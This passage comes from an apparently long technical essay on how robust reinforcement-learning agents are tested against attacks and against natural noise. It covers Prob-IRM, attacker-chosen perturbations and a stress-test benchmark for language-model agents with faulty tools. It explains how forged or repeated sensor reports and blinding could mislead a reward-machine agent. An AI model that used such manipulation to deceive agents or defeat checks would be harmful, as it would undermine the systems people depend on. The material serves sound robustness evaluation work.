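The agents in Nodari's experiments treat every label as true. Nodari later worked with a group that designed an agent that allows for wrong labels. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) described the first version of their method, Prob-IRM, for small grid worlds. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, October 2026) presented an extended version. The 2026 paper treats the attack experiments as experiments on noise, citing Nodari's thesis as evidence that sensor noise makes reward-machine agents skip parts of a task or pursue the wrong goal.

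The paper's main example is an office of 12 × 9 cells, where the agent has to visit a coffee machine and then an office. Each event has a sensor that sometimes misses the event or reports it falsely. The agent uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely the event is, given the report. Suppose the coffee sensor is right 99% of the time and 2 of the 108 cells have a coffee machine. If the sensor reports coffee, the probability that it is really there is

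(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65.

The probability is this low because coffee is rare, so even a good sensor produces many of its reports by mistake.

Instead of a single machine state, the agent keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state. After the report, it gives a probability of 0.65 to "has coffee" and 0.35 to "no coffee yet". At each step, the agent updates the belief by

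b′(u′) = Σ b(u) P(σ),

where the sum covers every state u and label set σ that would move the machine to u′. A neural network then chooses an action from the current observation and the belief.

Prob-IRM also learns the machine. From each recorded episode, it samples ten versions of what may have happened, keeping or dropping each event according to its probability. A logic program then searches for a simple machine that explains most of these versions, though it may leave unlikely ones unexplained. When the agent's beliefs disagree too often with how episodes end, the program searches for a better machine. The method assumes that the agent always observes with certainty whether an episode has ended and whether it succeeded.

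Parac and colleagues tested three tasks in the office and three in a continuous world of moving coloured balls. They set the sensors to confidence levels of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. In the main experiments, they usually added noise only to the sensor for the first required event.

| Task | Confidence 1.0 | Confidence 0.9 | Confidence 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, then office | Solved | Solved | Solved |
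| Coffee and mail in any order, then office | Solved | Solved | Solved |
| Four places in a fixed order | Solved | Solved | Worse, because of one difficult set of maps |
| Three tasks of touching coloured balls | Solved | Solved | Solved |

An earlier method that learns reward machines but treats its labels as correct did well on the office tasks with perfect sensors and much worse with noisy ones. In most of these tests, Prob-IRM did about as well as an agent given a correct, handmade reward machine, though it usually took longer to train.

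Parac and colleagues describe a confidence level of 0.8 as a 20% error rate, but they set the sensors so that a reported detection is correct with probability 0.8. If coffee machines occupy 2 of 108 cells, Bayes' rule implies that the sensor is wrong only about once in 213 steps. These results therefore don't show that Prob-IRM would cope with Nodari's experiments, in which 20% or 50% of label sets were disturbed.

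Agents struggled with longer tasks even at this level of noise. With a confidence of 0.8, they learned to visit up to three places in order, but performance began to fall with four and dropped sharply with five. The method relies on some sampled episodes having every event right, and these become rarer as the task grows. If each required event is sampled correctly with probability 0.8, all of them are correct in 51% of samples for three places but only 33% for five.

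Parac and colleagues also replaced the simulated sensors with trained classifiers, which made mistakes of both kinds and were more accurate for some events than for others. With these classifiers, both Prob-IRM and the agent with the handmade machine fell short of the best performance on the coffee task, the easiest of the three office tasks.

### When the same error repeats

The calculation relies on two kinds of independence. Parac and colleagues explicitly assume that the probability of each event depends only on its own sensor's report. The other kind is built into the belief update, which treats the labels at each step as new evidence.

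The paper shows what happens when the second kind fails. The agent stands in the coffee cell, pushes against a wall and stays where it is, so it receives the same label again. The belief that it has coffee changes as follows:

| Number of identical labels | Belief in "has coffee" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.96 |

After n labels, the belief is about 1 − 0.35ⁿ, or 0.96 after three. It should have stayed at 0.65, because the agent learned nothing after the first label and counted the same piece of evidence three times. If each reading had contained an independent error, three reports of coffee in the same cell would have justified even more confidence than 0.96.

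Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) had described this problem in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*. In one example, a robot has to clean a kitchen where each chore has a one in three chance of being done already. The robot can't see the kitchen from outside. If it waits there for t steps and treats the steps as independent, it assigns a probability of 1 − (2/3)ᵗ to the dishes being done. After ten steps that is 98%, although the true probability is still one in three.

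They also show that ignoring the uncertainty can be dangerous. Some agents treat an event as true if its probability is at least 0.5. A car with such an agent cannot see the traffic light when it crosses a junction in reverse, so it counts the light as green if lights are usually green. Training would then reward the car for reversing through junctions instead of waiting.

A later paper, *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024), uses a neural network with memory to learn how labels depend on each other over time. But Parac and colleagues point out that this network needs correct labels during training, which are not available if the sensors are always noisy. They left the problem of dependent labels unsolved in Prob-IRM and report that it had little practical effect in their experiments. The trained classifiers may be the exception, because a fixed classifier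 gives the same answer whenever it receives the same input, so its errors repeat each time the agent returns to a place. Performance on the easiest task suffered in the test that used these classifiers.

Parac and colleagues report no test of Prob-IRM against an attacker, so how it would perform against one has to be inferred. An attacker who can forge sensor reports could exploit the double counting by sending the same false report several times. If a sensor is right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of three false reports of coffee in a row is one in a million. An attacker can send three at any time, which would make the agent 96% sure that it had coffee, and it could then leave for the office without any.

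Blinding might work as well. In the same example, when the coffee sensor reports nothing, the agent puts the probability of coffee at 0.0002. If an attacker hid the report at the coffee machine, the agent would be almost certain that it was in the wrong place. A sensor that misses coffee by chance once in 100 readings will probably detect it at the next step, whereas an attacker can hide every report. A dirty lens could also make the sensor miss coffee repeatedly.

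## Does a denial-of-service test measure robustness to unforeseen noise?

Nodari chose denial of service as the attacker's aim partly because testing an agent against it can assess robustness not only to attackers but also to "unforeseen environmental noise", which the thesis describes as common in the real world. Nodari makes this claim about testing in one sentence and does not argue for it.

The reasoning behind it is easy to reconstruct. An attacker looks for the most harmful disturbance, so an agent that copes with the attacker ought to cope with anything milder. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

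1. No noise within the attacker's perturbation set and budget can lower the expected return further than the optimal attack does.
2. The attack used in the test is close to optimal.
3. The noise that the agent meets in service stays within the set and budget.
4. The worst case is informative about the average case.

If premises 1 to 3 hold, the test gives a minimum for the agent's return under noise. Premise 4 matters to an engineer who wants to know how well the agent will usually do.

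### Noise as an attacker that draws lots

Premise 1 is true, and the proof is short. Suppose that in state s the noise shows the agent the false observation ŝ with probability μ(ŝ | s), and that every such ŝ belongs to the perturbation set B(s). The noise is then an attacker that chooses at random. The agent's value under it satisfies

V_μ(s) = Σ over ŝ of μ(ŝ | s) × Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV_μ(s′)].

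The equation for V, the value under the optimal attack, is the same as the one for V_μ except that it takes the minimum over ŝ instead of the average. Let m be the smallest difference V_μ(s) − V(s) in any state. Replacing V_μ(s′) with V(s′) + m cannot raise the right-hand side of the equation for V_μ. The right-hand side then equals γm plus the average, over ŝ, of the quantity that the optimal attack minimises. An average is never below the minimum, so V_μ(s) ≥ V(s) + γm in every state. In the state where the difference is m, this gives m ≥ γm. Since γ is below 1, m cannot be negative, so noise never does more harm than the optimal attack.

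The result also covers noise that depends on its past values, such as a slow drift or a stuck sensor, because an attacker that uses past information has no advantage over a fixed policy that responds only to the current observation.

For the can-collecting robot, some ordinary gauge faults do less harm than the optimal attack, but one does just as much. The robot's expected return from a full battery is 13.8 without disturbance and 0 under the optimal attack on its gauge. If the gauge shows "high" or "low" at random with equal probability, the return is 7.2. A gauge stuck at "high" gives 8.75, and a gauge stuck at "low" gives 0.

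The minimum applies to the expected return, so a single noisy episode can still be worse. The noise must also stay within the attacker's budget in every episode. If the attacker may disturb at most 10 steps out of 100, noise that independently disturbs each step with a probability of 10% will disturb 10 steps on average, but it will exceed the limit in about 42% of episodes.

### A weak attack sets no minimum

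The proof compares noise with the optimal attack, but a tester can only measure the effect of the attack they found. That attack may be much weaker than the optimal one, so noise could still do more harm than the attack did in the test.

Nodari explains in the thesis that analysts assume an attacker has full knowledge of the victim because this gives an upper bound on the damage from any realistic attack. Nodari then drops this assumption and designs attacks that need as little knowledge as possible. These attacks are more realistic, but they don't provide the upper bound that the claim about noise depends on. In several of Nodari's comparisons, random removals of labels did more harm than planned ones.

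Well-equipped testers also miss the worst case. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, tested each of their agents against 2,328 learned attackers, compared with 30 to 200 in most earlier work. The attackers used three methods (Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD) with many different training settings. The table shows the lowest return that each method achieved against four agents, each hardened by a different training method:

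| Robot and training method | No attack | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, WocaR-RL | 5,666 | 401 | −89 | 51 |
| Hopper, SA-ATLA | 3,261 | 869 | 1,452 | 896 |
| Walker2d, PA-ATLA | 5,781 | 1,624 | 4,701 | 3,737 |
| Walker2d, Advis | 4,627 | 3,190 | 2,155 | 3,620 |

Robust Sarsa lowers the PA-ATLA Walker2d robot's return to 1,624. Someone who tested the robot only with SA-RL, even with 600 attackers, would have wrongly concluded that it keeps four-fifths of its return under attack. For the Advis robot on the same task, SA-RL is the strongest of the three attacks.

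The best attack settings also differ from agent to agent. Andam and colleagues trained six kinds of hardened agent and attacked each with 432 versions of PA-AD. The strongest 5% of versions against each agent, about 22, had little overlap with those for the other agents. A tester who reuses settings that worked on a different agent will therefore tend to overestimate robustness.

A proof that covers every permitted disturbance, such as one based on randomised smoothing, would remove the need to test the agent with a strong attack. So far, such proofs cover only small disturbances or guarantee only a very low minimum performance.

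### What the perturbation set leaves out

Although the tester chooses the perturbation set in advance, the test can still cover unforeseen noise, because the set can contain patterns that nobody thought of. If each pixel may change by up to 0.01, the set includes any sensor static, faint reflection or thin film of dust that stays within that limit, whether or not the tester had it in mind. The set doesn't include larger changes, or noise that affects the agent other than through the pixels.

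Gaussian noise can fall outside the set even when its standard deviation is only one third of the limit. Each value exceeds the limit only 0.27% of the time, but an Atari agent observes 28,224 values, so about 76 exceed it in each input. The chance that none does is around one in 10³³. For half of the inputs to stay inside the set, the limit would have to be 4.2 standard deviations.

The guarantee weakens only slightly if the noise rarely leaves the set. If it does so at some point in a share δ of episodes, the true expected return can fall below the guaranteed minimum by at most δ times the range of possible returns. This is because clipping every excursion back to the limit would make the minimum hold exactly, and would change only those episodes. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, a δ of 1% lowers the minimum by at most 0.42 points. But for the Gaussian noise in the example, δ is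 practically 100%, so the correction is useless.

A test that only falsifies observations does not cover lasting changes to the world, such as a heavier load or a rearranged room. Some weather changes both the observations and the world. Rain, for example, blurs a car's camera and lengthens its braking distance. If the attacker can alter only the image and the simulator's roads are dry, the test gives no lower bound on how well the car will perform on a wet day.

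### From the worst case to an ordinary day

Even a valid minimum may be a poor guide to typical performance. For the robot with the faulty gauge, a minimum of 0 equals the actual score under one fault but is far below it under another. The PA-AD attack made an ordinary Pong agent lose every point with changes of 0.0002 per input, a size at which random noise would do almost nothing. The resulting minimum of −21 doesn't help predict the agent's score under such noise, because −21 is the lowest possible score in Pong.

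An attack test could still be useful if it ranked agents in the same order as a noise test, even if its scores were very inaccurate. Liu, Lee and Sarkar (2024) provide some evidence on this in *A study of natural robustness of deep reinforcement learning algorithms*. They trained five common algorithms on five simulated robots without attacks, using six random seeds for each combination, and then disturbed either the observations or the actions.

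Some of the disturbances added an amount to each number, with a sign that was random, always the same as the number's, or always the opposite. Liu and colleagues suggest that these could represent extra friction or an extra load. The other disturbances were gradient attacks, two on the observations and one on the actions.

SAC and TD3 held up best under the simple disturbances. Under the gradient attack on actions, most of the algorithms did about equally well, but SAC's return dropped sharply even when the attack was weak. An engineer who relied on that attack would have rejected SAC despite its robustness to simple disturbances. The evidence on TD3 is less clear, because the paper calls it the most robust algorithm overall in one passage and one of the most sensitive to gradient attacks in another.

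Liu and colleagues measured the strength of the simple disturbances and the gradient attacks on different scales, so only the rankings are comparable. Some of the simple disturbances also do not resemble noise. Pushing every number against its sign is a crude strategy, and it was usually the most harmful of the simple methods. On the four-legged Ant robot, though, pushing the actions against their sign increased the return of most algorithms, so their policies were not optimal.

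### Hardened agents under other disturbances

If attack tests measured general robustness, agents trained to pass them should also cope better with other disturbances. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) tested this with changes that a camera or video link might produce: different brightness and contrast, compression, blur, a small rotation, a shift of one or two pixels, and a slight change of perspective. None of these changes uses information about the agent.

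Korkmaz compared ordinary Atari agents with agents trained to be more robust by two methods, SA-DDQN and RADIAL. Both methods penalise a network during training if a small change to its input could alter its choice of action. Korkmaz measured the share of the possible score that each agent lost, from 0 (none) to 1 (all), averaged over ten runs.

| Change to the image | BankHeist: SA-DDQN | BankHeist: RADIAL | BankHeist: ordinary | Pong: SA-DDQN | Pong: RADIAL | Pong: ordinary |
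|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.971 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Compression | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.962 |
| Perspective | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Blur | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.805 | 0.901 | 1.000 |
| Rotation | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Shift | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

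Nearly every agent collapsed under nearly every change, so hardening gave little protection. The exception was the SA-DDQN agent in BankHeist, which blur barely harmed. Blur averages out fine detail, and an agent trained to ignore faint changes in individual pixels might well depend less on that detail. But the RADIAL agent was not similarly protected against blur in the same game.

Because so many values are close to 1, the table cannot show which agents are more fragile. To compare them, Korkmaz varied the strength of the changes and found that the hardened agents failed earlier than ordinary ones over a wide range of strengths. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness of every pixel, apparently on a scale of 256 levels, made a hardened agent collapse but barely affected an ordinary one. Korkmaz's explanation is that attacks mostly add fine detail to an image, and that training against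 fine detail leaves an agent more exposed to broad changes, such as a shift in brightness.

The strengths in the table differ from game to game, and Korkmaz presumably chose them because they did harm. The results therefore show that small natural changes can defeat these agents, but not how often the changes that occur in a real camera would defeat them.

Changes to the scene itself give a milder verdict on hardening. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks controlled by the same agent make and serve soup. Before each game, they made up to three changes to the kitchen, such as leaving an onion or a dish on an empty counter. Some changes were random. A gradient attack selected others by estimating which objects would do most to change the agent's usual actions. The table averages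 the scores over six kitchen layouts:

| Training | Unchanged kitchen | Random changes | Chosen changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 374 | 46 | 18 |
| RADIAL, hardened against small input changes | 248 | 64 | 44 |
| Varied starting kitchens | 368 | 193 | 129 |
| BAT, the new method | 418 | 249 | 164 |

Even without an attacker, a few stray objects reduced the ordinary agent's score by 88%. RADIAL did somewhat better in the changed kitchens, though only in four of the six layouts when the changes were random, and its score in unchanged kitchens was a third lower. Training in varied kitchens helped far more, but it used random and chosen changes of the same kinds as the test, so those changes were no longer unforeseen for the two agents trained this way.

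The attack in this experiment was not always close to optimal. In the layout called Cross, the RADIAL agent scored lower after random changes (48) than after changes chosen by the attack (51). Wang and Liu had simplified the search by ignoring how each change would affect the rest of the game.

A driving study has a result that fits Nodari's claim better. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a car that has to turn left across oncoming traffic. They compared an ordinary agent with two hardened ones. DARRL had trained against an attacker that looks one step ahead, and their own IGCARL had trained against one that plans over many steps and gets its reward only from collisions. These are the percentages of successful turns:

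| Limit on each input, ε | Ordinary (SAC) | DARRL | IGCARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100 | 98.5 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 99.2 | 97.4 | 96.0 |
| 0.03 | 35.4 | 57.3 | 74.5 |
| 0.05 | 6.5 | 68.2 | 87.2 |

Fan and colleagues then added random noise of size 0.05. IGCARL's actions never changed by more than 0.15, while DARRL's changed by more than 0.2 a few times. They conclude that DARRL's robustness does not carry over well to random noise. The agent that did better under strong attacks also did better under noise, as we would expect from Nodari's claim.

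This is weak support, because two agents would rank in the same order half the time by chance. Fan and colleagues also measured how much noise changed the actions, not how often the car crashed, and they acknowledge that the noise might cause nothing worse than an uncomfortable ride. The noise was also probably weaker than the attack. They drew it from a sphere of radius 0.05, while the attacker could change every input by up to 0.05. With about 20 inputs, the attacker's L2 limit is about 4.5 times that of the noise.

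The table also shows that IGCARL succeeded more often at an attack limit of 0.05 than at 0.03. An optimal attacker would never do less harm with the larger limit, because it permits every change that the smaller one does. The attack at 0.05 was therefore well short of optimal, unless Fan and colleagues trained a separate agent for each limit.

### Strengths that nobody trained for

At a limit of 0.01, the ordinary driving agent did slightly better than both hardened agents, which outperformed it only under stronger attacks. An engineer who tests at one strength may therefore draw the wrong conclusion about another, even when the kind of disturbance stays the same.

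Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) studied this problem on the HalfCheetah robot in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*. They continued training an already trained agent while attacking its observations. When the attacks always had the same strength, the agent did well in tests at that strength but much less well when the attacks were considerably weaker or stronger. An agent trained against attacks of random strength coped with a wider range.

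The paper's own method adjusts the attack to the situation. Even a small disturbance can make the task impossible on a narrow bridge, and the agent then learns nothing from it, whereas on open ground the agent can recover from a large one. The method therefore limits the attacker at each step so that the agent can still achieve the worst-case return plus a share α of the gap between the worst-case and normal returns. For example, if the normal return is 10 and the worst attack would reduce it to 0, an α of 0.6 means that the agent must still be able to achieve a return of 6.

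The agent trained with α = 0.6 earned a higher return than the others, both without an attack and at every attack strength tested. Training with milder attacks thus produced broader robustness than training with attacks at a fixed strength. The main experiments used one robot and three random seeds, and they tested only gradient attacks. So they show that robustness can extend to unforeseen attack strengths, but they do not yet show that it extends to noise.

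Supporters of adversarial training often expect it to help against unforeseen disturbances too. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) asserts that a flight controller trained against a learning opponent generalises better to such disturbances than one trained on random disturbances. The results from Atari and Overcooked suggest that this depends on how closely what the opponent can do resembles the later disturbance. An opponent that pushes a simulated aircraft about gives the controller practice with something very like gusts of wind. Training against faint changes to pixels gives an agent no similar practice for a moved onion in Overcooked.

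*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives researchers a common tool for checking such expectations. It contains more than 60 tasks in which a tester can disturb the observations, rewards, actions or environment. The disturbance can be random noise, an attack, a change in the robot's body (such as a longer torso) or a change in its surroundings (such as wind). It can occur at every step, once per episode or at intervals. Gu and colleagues observe that researchers usually design a robust agent for one kind of disturbance and test it in a setting made for that purpose. In their own tests of existing methods, agents often fell short on the harder tasks even when only one part of the system was disturbed.

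### Language-model agents with faulty tools

The same confusion between noise and attack has appeared in tests of language-model agents. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 language models on tasks such as customer service, in which the agent talks to a simulated user and calls external programs. Records of real use showed that users commonly give vague or contradictory instructions, and that tools commonly fail, return incomplete data or report false information. A separate language model then added such problems to the tasks while keeping the tasks solvable.

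On one set of tasks, τ²-bench, faulty tools lowered every model's success rate more than unclear users did. GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 81% to 61% with faulty tools and to 72% with unclear users. GPT-4.1's fell from 56% to 30% with faulty tools and to 50% with unclear users.

Wang and colleagues call these disturbances noise, but they repeatedly revised the disturbing model's instructions to lower the success of a reference agent, OpenAI's o3, as much as possible. By the definitions used here, that is a denial-of-service attack built from realistic faults. The drop from 81% to 61% therefore does not estimate how much ordinary tool faults would lower success, and the published comparison does not include a test with randomly drawn faults that would provide such an estimate.

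The results also show that an attack's strength against one agent poorly predicts its strength against another. Faulty tools lowered o3's score on τ²-bench by 13 percentage points and every other model's by at least 16, even though the faults had been optimised against o3.

*Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) describes agents that were trained with imperfect users and tools and did better in noisy tests than conventionally trained agents. Training with noise also improved their results in clean tests. The gains from standard reinforcement learning shrank considerably under noise. This is further evidence that an agent learns to handle a kind of noise by practising on it, as in Overcooked.

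### What random trials would miss

The best defence of Nodari's claim is that an attack can expose failures that random noise rarely causes. If noise makes an agent fail in one episode out of N, a tester needs about 3N noisy episodes for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. The agent in the discussion of random noise fails only after three wrong actions in a row, which noise caused in one episode out of 170,000. A tester would need about half a million noisy episodes for the same chance of seeing it fail, while an attacker can make it fail in the first episode.

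Such failures can still matter in deployment. A fleet of 10,000 robots that each run ten episodes a day would encounter this failure more than once every two days. The attack test reveals a real weakness to noise that no random test of practical size would have found.

Real noise may also cause the failure far more often than the tester's noise does. For example, jamming can quickly reveal that a robot falls after 13 lost commands in a row. If the tester's noise drops each command independently, such a run almost never occurs, but a truck parked in front of the antenna causes one.

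Engineers usually train spacecraft landing programs on independent random disturbances, but disturbances on a real mission are often correlated in space and time. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing* (Leiva-Vélez, Gaston-Rozado and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary landing simulations in which a learned opponent exposed weaknesses that the usual random disturbances had missed. Early results also suggest that training against the opponent could help the program cope with disturbances it had not been trained on.

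According to this defence, an attack test is a search for weaknesses, and it can find some even when the attack is not optimal. But the test cannot prove that it has found them all, or show how often noise will cause the failures it finds. An owner needs to know how often they will occur before deciding whether they are worth fixing.

Importance sampling can help estimate how often failures would occur under realistic noise. The tester makes dangerous disturbances common in the simulator, then weights each episode by the probability of its disturbances under realistic noise divided by their probability in the test. If a fatal sequence has a probability of one in a million under real noise and one in ten in the test, each occurrence counts as 1/100,000 of a failure. Andam and colleagues apply the same weighting in reverse, using ordinary episodes to estimate returns under attack. They warn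 that the estimates become unreliable in long episodes because the weights multiply at every step. The method also needs a realistic model of the noise, which nobody has for unforeseen noise.

### What a test of both should report

A tester who wants to draw conclusions about both attacks and noise has to test both. The noise should have the same limit on each input and the same number of disturbed steps as the attack, so that any difference in return comes from the attacker's choices. A second noise run should use the strength measured on the real sensors, which may be much larger or smaller than the attack's limit. The tester could also apply random changes at the moments the attacker chose, and attacker-chosen changes at random moments, to separate the effect of timing from the effect of the changes themselves.

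For the attack, the report should give the number of attackers, the range of settings tried and the lowest return that any attacker achieved. Trying many attacks and settings can take a lot of computation. Andam and colleagues needed about 8,300 hours of processor time per simulated robot to attack agents trained by six methods. When they tried up to 56 randomly selected settings of the Robust Sarsa attack instead of all 432, the results came close to the full search but never beat it.

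The noise should include independent and correlated errors, missing signals, and lasting changes to the robot or its surroundings. To support a claim about unforeseen noise, the tester should keep at least one kind of noise out of the agent's training and out of all decisions about its design. Otherwise the test measures only how well the agent copes with noise its designers expected. If the aim is to find out whether attack results predict noise results, the tester also needs enough agents to make a chance match unlikely. With five agents, the rankings under attack and under noise would match exactly by chance only once in 120 times.

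A single summary figure is not enough to describe the returns. The average over noisy episodes predicts what the owner will get if the noise is realistic, but an average over attackers is not meaningful because a real attacker will use the best attack available. Andam and colleagues compared five agents under 432 attacks, and both the mean and the median ranked an agent with catastrophic failures above the one that had none.

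They recommend reporting the minimum together with the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction α of results. The choice of α can change which method ranks higher. On Walker2d, their method did better than a simpler one when α covered the worst 2% of attackers or fewer, and the simpler one did better at larger α.

CVaR also works for noisy episodes. Suppose one agent earns 100 in 99% of episodes and −500 in the rest, while another always earns 92. The first has the higher average, at 94, but its CVaR over the worst 1% of episodes is −500. A 50-episode test has a 61% chance of missing the failure entirely, and it takes about 300 episodes to reduce that chance to 5%.
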